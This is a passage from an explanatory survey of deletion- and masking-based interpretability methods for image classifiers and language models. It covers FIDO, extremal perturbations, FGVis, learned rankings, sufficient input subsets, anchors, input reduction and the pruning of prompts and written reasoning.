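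Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which design choices matter in such networks. Combining both objectives gave the lowest localisation error. For a fixed classifier, filling the gaps with either of two image generators raised the error from 36.1 per cent to over 39. Training their best masking network on only ten pictures per class raised the error by just 0.7 percentage points. Training the classifier alongside the masking network lowered the error to 33.2 per cent, but Phang and colleagues warn that the resulting masks show what any classifier might use and may be inadequate for explaining a specific one.

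### Random masks and generated fills

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, returned to a separate search for each picture but changed both the mask and the replacement. Their method, FIDO, learns a removal rate for each pixel. Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of masks at random, removing each pixel with its current probability.
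2. Fill the gaps with an image generator that receives only the kept pixels.
3. Run the classifier on the results and average the log-odds, plus a penalty for size.
4. Adjust the removal rates to lower the cost.

The rates after 300 steps form the heatmap. One picture takes about a minute on a single graphics processor (GPU).

Because each pixel is either fully kept or fully removed, a mask can no longer draw faint patterns by partly removing pixels. The generated fill also avoids the unnatural look of blur. Neither change was enough alone. On 1,000 pictures, Chang and colleagues used the crop measure to compare the original search with theirs:

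| Search | Blur | Generated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.097 | 0.535 at the best setting |
| FIDO | 0.763 | −0.092 |

Another test measured how many pixels had to be replaced with generated content, in order of importance, to lower the log-odds by a given amount. FIDO needed the fewest when it used the same generator as the test, which favours it. But FIDO with two other context-based fills also beat blur and random colours, so the shared generator does not explain the whole advantage.

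FIDO's localisation error was 57.0 per cent, worse than the 46.9 per cent for a central box. Chang and colleagues reply that their masks pick out small informative areas, including context. In one picture, the mask marked part of the net around a fish.

They also found more artefacts in the deletion game than in the preservation game, and used the preservation game for their main results. They attribute the difference to the 999 other classes that can replace the original label, which give the search many ways to succeed. Fong and Vedaldi had compared masks by eye and preferred those from the deletion game, so the choice between the games seems to depend on the rest of the method.

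A generated fill makes small preservation masks harder to interpret. If the mask keeps a goose's beak, the generator may paint back some of the goose. The beak is then enough for the generator and classifier together, but may not be enough for the classifier alone. This is plausible because, when Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 pictures, the strongest generators restored more of the correct class's probability than blur did. They counted this as a success, since random gaps should leave the object recognisable. Running the classifier on the kept region with a plain grey surround would show whether the region is enough without the generator.

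FIDO also keeps the size penalty, a smoothness penalty and a coarse 56-by-56 grid. The formulas are worth checking before programming it, because the paper appears to have swapped the two size penalties. As printed, the deletion game penalises kept pixels and the preservation game penalises removed ones, so removing every pixel in the deletion game would incur no size penalty.

### Fixing the area in advance

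Fong and colleagues replaced the size penalty with a fixed area. They chose a fraction of the picture to keep, then searched for the smooth mask of that size that gave the highest score when the rest was blurred. They ran this search separately for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the picture, with 1,600 steps each time. They used the term "extremal perturbation" for the smallest mask with which the picture scored at least as high as it did intact.

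To hold the area constant, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a template of zeros followed by ones. For five pixels and an area of 40 per cent, the template is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) has a squared distance of 0.22 from the template. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right total but a squared distance of 1.2. This sorting loss therefore pushes the values towards 0 and 1 as well as towards the right area. Fong and colleagues still give the loss a weight, but they make it so large that its exact value should hardly affect the result.

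The masks are smooth by construction, so the search needs no smoothness penalty. It adjusts a small grid of values, and each value spreads to nearby pixels, weakening with distance. Each pixel takes the largest value that reaches it. Taking the maximum keeps an isolated 1 at 1, where an average would lower it, and still limits how sharply the mask can change. In practice, the method uses a softened maximum, which gives the search better gradients.

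The sweep over areas shows how the score changes as more of the picture is kept or removed. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent gave a higher score than the whole picture, and removing about 20 per cent lowered the score almost as far as blurring everything. Small masks often picked out a distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk, and larger ones covered more of the object.

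On the pointing test, the method beat RISE on both networks and both picture collections, but it beat Grad-CAM in only one of the four combinations of network and collection. The test needs a highest point, which an on-or-off mask doesn't have, so Fong and colleagues had to add up the masks for several areas and blur the sum.

They also define a hybrid game, which maximises the score of the kept region minus the score of the rest. Like Dabkowski and Gal's combined objective, it hides how patches interact. Suppose one model gives a score of 0.9 when either patch A or patch B is present, another gives 0.9 only when both are, and each gives 0.1 otherwise. Keeping A alone gives a difference of 0 in both models, and keeping both patches gives 0.8. The objective has the same value in both models for every mask, so no search that uses it can tell them apart. Reporting the two scores separately would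 solve the problem without extra computation.

### Whether a smaller mask could do as well

Fong and colleagues claim that, since each of their masks is the smallest that reaches the required score, any smaller mask must fall short. A single mask would then describe a whole family of deletions. The reasoning is sound if the search has found the best possible mask at every smaller area, but the method does not guarantee this.

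The search follows the gradient from a fully kept picture and can stop at a mask that no small change improves. Suppose the label can be produced by either two distant patches that together cover 10 per cent of the picture or one compact region that covers 20 per cent. If the search for a 10 per cent mask stops at part of the compact region, it fails, and the method reports a minimum of 20 per cent instead of 10.

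The sweep also tests only some mask areas, so if 10 per cent fails and 20 per cent succeeds, the true minimum could be 11 per cent. The search considers only smooth masks and one kind of blur, so a scattered set of pixels or another replacement might succeed with a smaller area.

Fong and colleagues found that the score rose with the area, up to the reported minimum, for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation pictures. This check helps detect erratic searches, but a search that found second-best masks at every area could also produce steadily rising scores.

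One run of the classifier can confirm that a 20 per cent mask is enough, but it can't show that no smaller mask is enough, because a huge number of smaller masks remain untested and any one of them could be a counterexample. An investigator should therefore try several starting masks and some areas between the published ones, then report the area as the smallest found.

### Masks for single pixels

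Smooth masks cannot follow the wires of a fence or mark a tiny lesion. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) introduced a finer method, FGVis, in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. It gives each of a pixel's three colour channels its own mask value and replaces removed values with zero, which displays as grey.

This much freedom would normally allow adversarial patterns. To prevent them, FGVis compares each internal unit's output for the edited picture with its output for the original. A unit that gave 2.0 for the original may range from 0 to 2.0, and one that gave 0 should stay at 0. Whenever a unit leaves its range, the method blocks the gradient through that unit, so the gradient doesn't guide the search to push it further. The classifier's own calculation stays unchanged.

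Wagner and colleagues tested this filter on a task that should be impossible. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for a mask that would produce the class to which the network had given the lowest probability. Without the filter, the search succeeded every time on all four networks. In one case, the network classified a masked picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a "limousine" with a probability of 1. With the filter, the success rate was 0.2 per cent on one network and zero on the others.

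That test used the generation game, which has the same objective as the preservation game but starts from an empty picture and restores pixels. The repression game also starts from an empty picture, but has the same objective as the deletion game. Since the games in each pair differ only in their starting point, a large difference between their results would point to a fault in the search. Wagner and colleagues compared the results by eye and found each pair similar.

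The test is strong evidence that the filter stops a search from producing a class that isn't in the picture. It is weaker evidence that the filter works in the deletion game, which produced most of the paper's results. The filter allows any unit's output to shrink, so a mask might still turn off a unit with a pattern that leaves the visible feature in place. The filter can also block genuine effects, because a unit may be inactive only while another part of the picture suppresses it, and deleting that part may activate it.

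In a test that removed pixels in order of importance, the average score for ResNet-50 was 0.064 with FGVis and 0.108 with RISE, where lower is better. The test favours FGVis because both set removed pixels to zero.

The masks for school buses kept a lot of yellow, while those for minivans mostly kept edges. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of the original pictures. Only 8.3 per cent of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3 per cent of the minivans. This is more convincing evidence that the classifier uses colour to recognise school buses, because it does not rely on any mask.

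The finer detail also helped with eye scans of people with diabetes. With a required overlap of 50 per cent, FGVis detected small red dots in 86 per cent of the scans that contained them, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier heatmap method. However, FGVis did slightly worse on the three larger kinds of lesion. It is also slow, running 500 steps for each of up to 13 size penalties. Its masks for ResNet-50 show an unexplained grid pattern that extends faintly beyond the object.

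### Learning to rank every pixel

Two methods from 2026 again train a network, but have it rank all the pixels instead of drawing one region. They train it directly on deletion and insertion curves, which track the classifier's score as pixels are deleted from the picture, or restored to an emptied one, in order of importance. A good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. These measures have faults, such as sensitivity to what replaces the deleted pixels, and a network trained on them can inherit those faults.

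The main obstacle is that sorting has no useful gradient, because a slight change in a pixel's value usually leaves its rank unchanged. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, solve this with soft ranks, so that a region can be partly third and partly fourth. Their method, AHA, trains as follows:

1. The explaining network receives a picture and a class, and gives every pixel an importance value.
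2. The method averages these values over the cells of a grid, whose size and position change at random so that the network cannot exploit a fixed layout.
3. It compares the averages with evenly spaced target values, adds noise and computes the soft ranks.
4. It builds deletion and insertion masks at 16 points along the curves and runs the classifier on the edited pictures.
5. It adjusts the explaining network to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area, with a small penalty for isolated peaks.

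Training for one classifier, a vision transformer, took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. Schinagl and colleagues then compared AHA with MDA, an earlier method that searches separately for the best order of patches in each picture. They used 50,000 pictures and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements.

| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
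| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three further steps on each picture | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

AHA therefore matched or beat the separate search at a small fraction of its running time. Results were mixed on measures AHA had not trained on. MDA was slightly better when the size of the importance values counted as well as their order, and AHA was better on a test designed to stop the mask's shape from revealing the class. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that the time AHA saves makes up for its elapsed training time after about 1,200 pictures. Counting the hours on all four GPUs raises that figure to roughly 4,800, ignoring differences between the GPU models.

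In one pass, AHA's network doesn't use the classifier's internals, so its map depends only on the picture and the chosen class. The map can therefore be out of date as soon as someone updates the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues showed this by retraining the classifier to associate a white circle with sunglasses. In their examples, the existing AHA network at first highlighted the usual features of the class instead of the circle. The map shifted to the circle after a few further steps that used the retrained classifier.

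Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, connect their explaining network to the classifier's internal layers so that its maps respond to changes in the classifier. Their method, Ra-NEM, picks six pixel counts at random for each training picture. For each count k, it adds noise to the importance values, keeps the k pixels with the highest resulting values and replaces the others with zero, blur or noise. It then adjusts the explaining network to raise the probability of the original label. The masks are on-or-off, and Ra-NEM uses a smooth approximation of them only for the gradient. Training took 12 to 16 minutes on 10,000 pictures.

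They compared it with RISE and with extremal perturbations at a fixed area of 10 per cent, on 1,000 pictures. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Extremal perturbations | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.436 | 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.251 | 0.253 |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.384 | 0.336 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.474 | 0.532 |
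| Average time, seconds | 0.004 | 4.7 | 12.8 |

The comparison is unfair to extremal perturbations, as Møller and colleagues acknowledge, because a single mask of fixed area is not meant to rank pixels. The comparison with RISE is fairer, and Ra-NEM did better on three of the four classifiers. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts a ranking without testing it on the picture being explained. They also measured how much of a picture had to be removed before the label changed, which is close to the aim of the original game. For ResNet-50, this was 16.8 per cent with Ra-NEM and 24.2 per cent with RISE.

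Even with faster training, a ranking can give the best set of pixels at every size only if each best set contains all the smaller ones. Suppose the best single patch is C, with a score of 0.5, and the best pair is A and B, with a score of 0.9. A ranking that starts with C cannot have A and B as its first two patches. Extremal perturbations can find both C and the pair A and B because they use a separate search for each area. Møller and colleagues accept that the assumption of nested best sets is unrealistic for many models, but argue that the ranking is still a reasonable compromise across sizes.

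For thousands of pictures, a trained ranking is the practical choice. For a single important decision, it is safer to run a separate search, then delete the region it marks and fill it with a replacement that the search did not use. The computing requirements below come from different hardware and are only a rough guide.

| Version | Objective | Replacement | Guard against artefacts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
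| Original game | Small removal, low score | Blur | Coarse grid, smoothness penalty, random shifts | 300 steps per picture |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | One region both sufficient and destroying | Blur or noisy random colour | Smoothness penalty, varied replacements, trained network | Training on 250,000 pictures, then over 100 pictures per second |
| FIDO | Small region kept, high score | Generated fill | On-or-off masks, realistic fills, coarse grid, smoothness penalty | About 1 minute per picture |
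| Extremal perturbations | Highest score for a fixed area | Blur | Masks smooth by construction | 1,600 steps per area |
| FGVis | Deletion or preservation, from a full or empty picture | Zero (grey) | Gradient filter on internal units | 500 steps for each of up to 13 penalties |
| AHA | Best deletion and insertion curves | Reference picture, such as black, grey or blur | Varying grid, penalty for isolated peaks | 4.5 hours of training on four GPUs, then 0.016 seconds per picture |
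| Ra-NEM | High score for the top k pixels, with k random | Zero, blur or noise | On-or-off masks, varied replacements | 12 to 16 minutes of training, then 0.004 seconds per picture |

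## Finding the smallest input that keeps the decision

Most searches in the deletion game adjust a mask gradually, which suits pixels. But words and table columns are usually either present or absent, and many models are available only through a web service that returns a score. Backward selection, a greedy form of the preservation game, works in both situations. Zhou and colleagues used a version of it to reduce pictures of scenes to a few segments.

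### Backward selection step by step

1. Remove each remaining feature in turn, record the score and put the feature back.
2. Permanently remove the feature whose loss leaves the highest score.
3. Repeat with the features that are left until the decision changes.

The table applies this to the film review from the start, with a few more invented scores.

| Word removed | Words left | Probability of "positive" |
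|---|---|---|
| none | slow but wonderful and moving | 0.95 |
| slow | but wonderful and moving | 0.99 |
| and | but wonderful moving | 0.99 |
| but | wonderful moving | 0.98 |
| wonderful | moving | 0.93 |
| moving | nothing | 0.50 |

If the decision requires a score of at least 0.85, "moving" is enough to keep it. Leave-one-out ranked "wonderful" far above "moving" because it measured each word's effect with all the other words still in the review. Backward selection measures the effects again after every removal. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), which prunes language models' written reasoning this way, says this is why the method captures interactions between tokens.

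With n features, the full search takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 runs after the first. That is 15 runs for five words, about 525,000 for a 32-by-32-pixel image, and about 4 billion for a 299-by-299-pixel image.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, built a general method on this search. The investigator sets a threshold τ, and a sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features that scores at least τ when everything else is replaced. The method looks for a collection of such subsets that don't overlap and that meet three conditions:

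- Each subset reaches τ on its own.
- No smaller set inside it reaches τ.
- When all the subsets are gone, the rest of the input scores below τ.

The search removes every feature, then restores them in reverse order of removal until the score reaches the threshold τ. It continues removing features after the score first falls below τ because the score can dip and then recover as more features are removed. After finding a subset, the search deletes it and looks for another in the rest of the input.

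With τ = 0.85, the film review yields two subsets, "moving" and "wonderful". A model that needed both words would yield one subset containing both. The subsets found also depend on the threshold. At τ = 0.9, the method would stop after "moving", because the rest of the review scores only 0.86, and would miss "wonderful", which scores 0.90 on its own.

The method also returns nothing when an input made up only of replacement values reaches the threshold, because the model then makes that decision by default. Carter and colleagues replaced each feature with its average over the dataset, after finding that zeros changed the predictions more.

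Carter and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, a task for which biologists know the binding patterns. Across 422 datasets, the subsets it found were closer to the known patterns than those built from LIME, Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out scores. This is good evidence for the method if the networks had learned the known patterns, which the researchers infer from the networks' accuracy. In a test on beer reviews, the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma often did not preserve a network's prediction about aroma on their own.

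### Anchors

A sufficient input subset only has to work with one replacement. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require the decision to hold across many sampled contexts. Their explanation is a rule A, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'". If x is the original input and z is an altered input that still satisfies the rule, A is an anchor when

P(model's decision on z = its decision on x, given that z satisfies A) ≥ τ,

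with τ set to 0.95. For "This movie is not bad", the method keeps "not" and "bad", replaces other words at random with similar words of the same grammatical type, and checks that the prediction stays positive at least 95 per cent of the time. If several rules qualify, it prefers the one that applies to the most altered inputs.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds a condition at each step. It keeps the ten best candidates instead of only the best one, so a poor early choice does less harm. It uses most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

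In one study, 26 students of machine learning predicted a model's answers to new questions about a picture. After seeing one anchor, they got 93.0 per cent of their predictions right, compared with 57.5 per cent after a LIME explanation and 61.5 per cent with no explanation. But they made predictions for only 31.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 71.5 per cent with LIME. The anchors seem to have helped mainly because participants could tell when they didn't apply.

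Near a decision boundary, almost any change can flip the prediction, so anchors need many conditions. A model gave one census record a 0.57 probability of an income above $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the record's twelve attributes. The guarantee also covers only the contexts the investigator samples. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues placed the kept segments over unrelated pictures, and acknowledge that the resulting images were quite unrealistic.

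### How hard it is to find the smallest subset

Under the strictest definition, a subset of features is sufficient only if the decision stays the same for every possible combination of the other features' values. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check and to find such subsets for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

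| Model | Checking a given subset | Deciding whether one of at most k features exists |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision diagram, a generalised decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Problems solvable in polynomial time stay manageable as inputs grow. For a neural network, one counterexample proves that a subset is not sufficient, but confirming that none exists can mean searching through combinations whose number doubles with each removed feature. Finding a small subset is harder still, because complexity theorists believe its class, Σ₂ᵖ, lies beyond NP.

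Accepting a high probability instead of certainty, as anchors do, does not make the problem easier in general. In 2021, Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved that this version is complete for an even harder class, NP^PP, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset even roughly as small as the smallest unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easier. Using a single fixed replacement also means that checking a subset takes only one run, but n features still have 2ⁿ subsets. Researchers therefore use greedy searches, which give a weaker guarantee. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from the resulting subset drops the score below the threshold. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, prove the same for a greedy search over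 the steps of a model's written reasoning, and point out that a smaller subset may still exist.

Suppose a classifier gives "wonderful, not bad" a score of 0.97, and the threshold is 0.85. The score is 0.80 without "wonderful", 0.40 without "not" and 0.60 without "bad". The search continues from "not bad", but either word alone scores even lower, so it returns all three words. It misses "wonderful" alone, which scores 0.90. As with extremal perturbations, the result is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest input that keeps the decision.

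Language models often fail to meet even the weaker guarantee when they search for minimal subsets. In tests described in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), Haiku 4.5 found the exact minimal set of features in 58 per cent of cases and Flash-Lite in 16 per cent. A common error was to name one feature too many. The rates rose to 75 and 43 per cent when the models were also told to drop any feature whose removal keeps the decision.

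### Questions cut to two words

A small sufficient subset should show what the model needs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that the words left over often made no sense. Their version of backward selection, called input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence while the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest result, they followed up to five alternatives at a time. They used three tasks:

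| Task | Shortened | Left intact | Average length of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, finding the answer to a question in a passage | question | passage | 2.27 words |
| SNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | second sentence | first sentence | 1.50 words |
| VQA, answering a question about a picture | question | picture | 2.30 words |

In the best-known example, deleting words reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still chose the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

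People could not answer most of the shortened questions. On SQuAD, their F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11 to 40.60 per cent. When Feng and colleagues showed people each reduced SQuAD question beside a version cut at random to the same length, people preferred the reduced question only 53.7 per cent of the time.

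Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability on complete inputs, but does not teach it to be less confident when an input no longer makes sense. Overfitting late in training does not seem to be the cause, because versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training behaved similarly.

They then trained the models further to be unsure about the reduced inputs. The new objective was to maximise

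Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

where the first sum covers ordinary examples x with correct answers y, and the second covers reduced inputs x̃. H is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and human F1 on these questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. "Did" became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

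Longer questions contain more information, but length does not explain the whole improvement. People now preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to random ones of equal length 62.75 per cent of the time, and training on randomly shortened inputs did not make the reduced inputs longer. These results still show only that the models became less confident about fragments, which the new objective rewarded. A separate test would be needed to show whether they also process complete questions differently.

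The "did" example has another possible explanation. The model still had the whole passage, and it may give "Colorado Springs experiments" as its default answer whenever the question is uninformative. Running it with an empty question would test this. The model also answered correctly when "Broncos" was deleted from a question about where the team practised for the Super Bowl, even though the passage also said where the Panthers practised. This does not prove that the name has no effect in the complete question. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a better test, because the answer should then change if the model uses the name.

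### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found a similar effect in pictures. They say a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they ran backward selection on the score for the predicted class, kept the last 5 per cent of pixels (about 51), and replaced the rest with the dataset average.

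The network ResNet18 classified these remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent for intact pictures, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Four people shown 100 of the remnants named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time. With half of the pixels visible, they reached only 68.2 per cent.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the remnants alone and tested them on the remnants of other pictures. The ResNet18 networks reached 95.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.3 per cent when the 5 per cent of pixels came from random positions. Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns, which hold across the dataset even though people can't see them.

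However, networks trained on intact pictures usually misclassified remnants chosen with a different network. The ResNet18 used to choose the pixels classified the remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Another ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached 25.8 per cent, and two other designs reached 27.5 and 29.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

### Real patterns, masking or leaked labels

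Real but meaningless patterns are one possible explanation, but there are two others. Masking may create the effect, because a picture that is 95 per cent grey is unlike anything in the training data. The choice of pixels may also encode the label, because the pixels were selected to support a network's prediction.

Masking alone does not lead the original network to the right class, since ResNet18 was correct only 10.1 per cent of the time when given a random 5 per cent of the pixels. But backward selection tries about half a million altered versions of each picture and keeps those that score highly, so it could find pixels that trigger the class only against a grey background. The poor transfer between networks fits this explanation, and it also fits the view of Carter and colleagues that the data contain many patterns and each network learns different ones. It does show that a typical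 remnant does not contain evidence that every accurate classifier would recognise.

Inflated confidence doesn't fully explain why such small subsets are enough either. Carter and colleagues rescaled ResNet18's confidence to better match its accuracy, then looked for subsets that reached 99 per cent confidence. The average subset grew only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the picture. Networks trained with a random fifth of the pixels missing needed larger subsets. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt meaningless patterns, but a network trained on incomplete pictures may also be harder to mislead with a masked one.

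The results of the retraining experiment depend heavily on which network chose the pixels, although the experiment looks like the best evidence for real patterns. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on intact pictures | New network trained on the remnants | That design's accuracy on intact pictures | New network's accuracy on remnants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
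| ResNet18 | 95.2 | ResNet20 | 92.5 | 94.9 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | VGG16 | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | ResNet18 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | ResNet18 | 95.2 | 92.6 |

ResNet20 did better on the 5 per cent of pixels chosen by ResNet18 than on whole pictures, but ResNet18 did worse on the pixels chosen by ResNet20 than on whole pictures. This is probably because the chosen pixels reveal the choosing network's prediction, whether right or wrong. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using the predicted class to avoid adding information about the true class to misclassified pictures. Since the prediction is usually right, the selection can still reveal the true class for most pictures. The near-perfect accuracy of the new networks therefore does not show that the original networks use these patterns in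 intact pictures.

The random pixels give cleaner evidence, because no network chose them. Their accuracy of 51.3 per cent, about five times chance, shows that scattered pixels contain real information about the class. On the larger pictures of ImageNet, an Inception v3 network reached 64.5 per cent when trained on a random 10 per cent of the pixels and 71.4 per cent when trained on chosen ones. Top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses, was higher with the random pixels, at 85.4 per cent compared with 83.7. Most of the ImageNet accuracy can therefore be reached without specially selecting the pixels.

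One could test how much the selection itself reveals by training a network on images that show only the kept pixels, all painted the same colour. High accuracy would then have to come from the pixels' positions. Carter and colleagues do not report such a test.

Conclusions about where the pixels lie are less certain. For ResNet20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but the cluster disappeared when the search broke ties at random. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that sufficient pixels clustered at the borders and inferred that the network relied on backgrounds. They used a faster, gradient-based version of the search that removes 100 pixels at a time. A gradient-based search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, even though it removed only one pixel at a time there, so the search method may partly explain the border pattern on ImageNet.

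The case for real patterns is stronger for the shortened sentences. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain as a quirk of the first model. Other researchers had already shown that a model can learn to predict many SNLI labels from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote those sentences had habits of wording that hinted at the label.

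### Reducing prompts and written reasoning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that much of a language model's input can be removed. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) removed the 20 per cent of each prompt that an attribution method rated least important, and most models performed as well as before on four language tasks. These results are averages, so individual answers may have changed.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) come closer to input reduction. They used delta debugging, a software-testing technique that removes large chunks first and then progressively smaller ones. Their prompt contained a 1,749-character worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a removal only if the model's output for two pairs of new requests stayed the same in both the original run and a repeat.

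Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, an average of 65.3 per cent of the example could be removed. The parts that explained how one request related to the previous one were removed most often, while labels such as "P1" were more likely to remain. Unlike "did", these labels have an obvious function, since the output had to follow the same format. The study used only one worked example, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

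The shortest examples transferred worst, much like the 5 per cent remnants. With random sampling turned off, Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens, but other models given that version averaged about 49 per cent accuracy. Qwen-2.5-32B's version, at about 63 tokens, produced no usable output in any other model. Gemma-2-9B's version, at about 90 tokens, averaged 96.7 per cent. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that aggressive shortening removes content that other models need, even though the original model can do without it.

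Chowdhury and Manocha used a greedy search to remove steps from the reasoning that models write before answering. On average, the search removed 46 per cent of the steps, and the model kept its answer in 86 per cent of cases. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5's reasoning shrank from an average of 9.8 steps to 3.8, with 96 per cent of answers unchanged. Chowdhury and Manocha make no claim about the model's internal computation. The search can also remove a step because a later one already contains its result, so the remaining steps may not be those that led the model to the answer.

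Deciding what counts as keeping the decision is harder when a model writes free text. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), removing "and" from 17 words earlier in the text changed a model's most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". When asked, the same model had judged "and" irrelevant. But "complete" had a probability of only 14.4 per cent before the removal, and "significant" had 12.1 per cent after it, so a small shift may have been enough to change which word ranked first. For outputs this uncertain, an investigator should set a limit on how far the probabilities may move, because looking only at the top word can exaggerate the effect of a removal.

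## Removing words and passages from a language model's prompt

Shortening a prompt can show how little text a language model needs to give the same answer, but not how much each part of the full prompt contributed. To measure that, the investigator has to choose which units to remove, which parts of the prompt to leave alone and which number to read from the output. These choices are mostly settled in advance for an ordinary classifier, but a language model's prompt mixes instructions, a question, documents and the markers of the chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's turns from the model's. The output may also be anything from one label to several paragraphs.

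### Units, fixed parts and scores

The deleted unit can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. Smaller units locate the evidence more exactly, but they need more runs and leave more broken text. If a prompt has 2,000 tokens in sentences of 20 tokens each, deleting one token at a time takes 2,000 runs, while deleting one sentence at a time takes 100.

| Unit removed | Runs for leave-one-out | Further runs to test every pair |
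|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,001 | 1,999,000 |
| Sentence | 101 | 4,950 |

Each run processes nearly the whole prompt, so leave-one-out takes about 4 million tokens of input when deleting single tokens and about 200,000 when deleting sentences. Deleting whole documents is enough if you only need to know which of several sources the model used.

The parts of the prompt that define the task normally stay in place. Without the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative", a model may start writing a summary, and the label's probability drops sharply for a reason unrelated to the review. In tests on film reviews and reading comprehension, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) removed tokens only from the review or the supporting paragraph. It left the rest of the prompt intact because an incomplete sentence just before the answer creates its own artefacts.

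When a language model answers with a one-word label, comparing the probabilities of the two labels separates a change of decision from a change of format. The probability of one label alone can't do this, because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. "Positive" can become less likely just because the model is now more likely to begin its answer with "The". Suppose a removal cuts "positive" from 0.60 to 0.30 and "negative" from 0.30 to 0.15, and other words gain the difference. The probability of "positive" has halved, but it is still twice that of "negative", as it was before the removal.

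For a longer answer, the investigator usually keeps the original response and measures how likely the model would be to write it again from the altered prompt. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This takes one run per removal and no new writing. Because a product shrinks with length, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, average over the n tokens of the response y:

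score = exp( (1/n) · Σ_t log p(y_t | altered prompt, earlier tokens of y) )

When the response is fixed, its earlier words help predict its later ones. If it contains "Colorado Springs", "Springs" stays likely after "Colorado" whatever the prompt contains, so almost all of the drop falls on "Colorado". The effect is larger when the model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning already states the answer and the investigator scores only the final line, deleting the evidence from the prompt may change the score very little.

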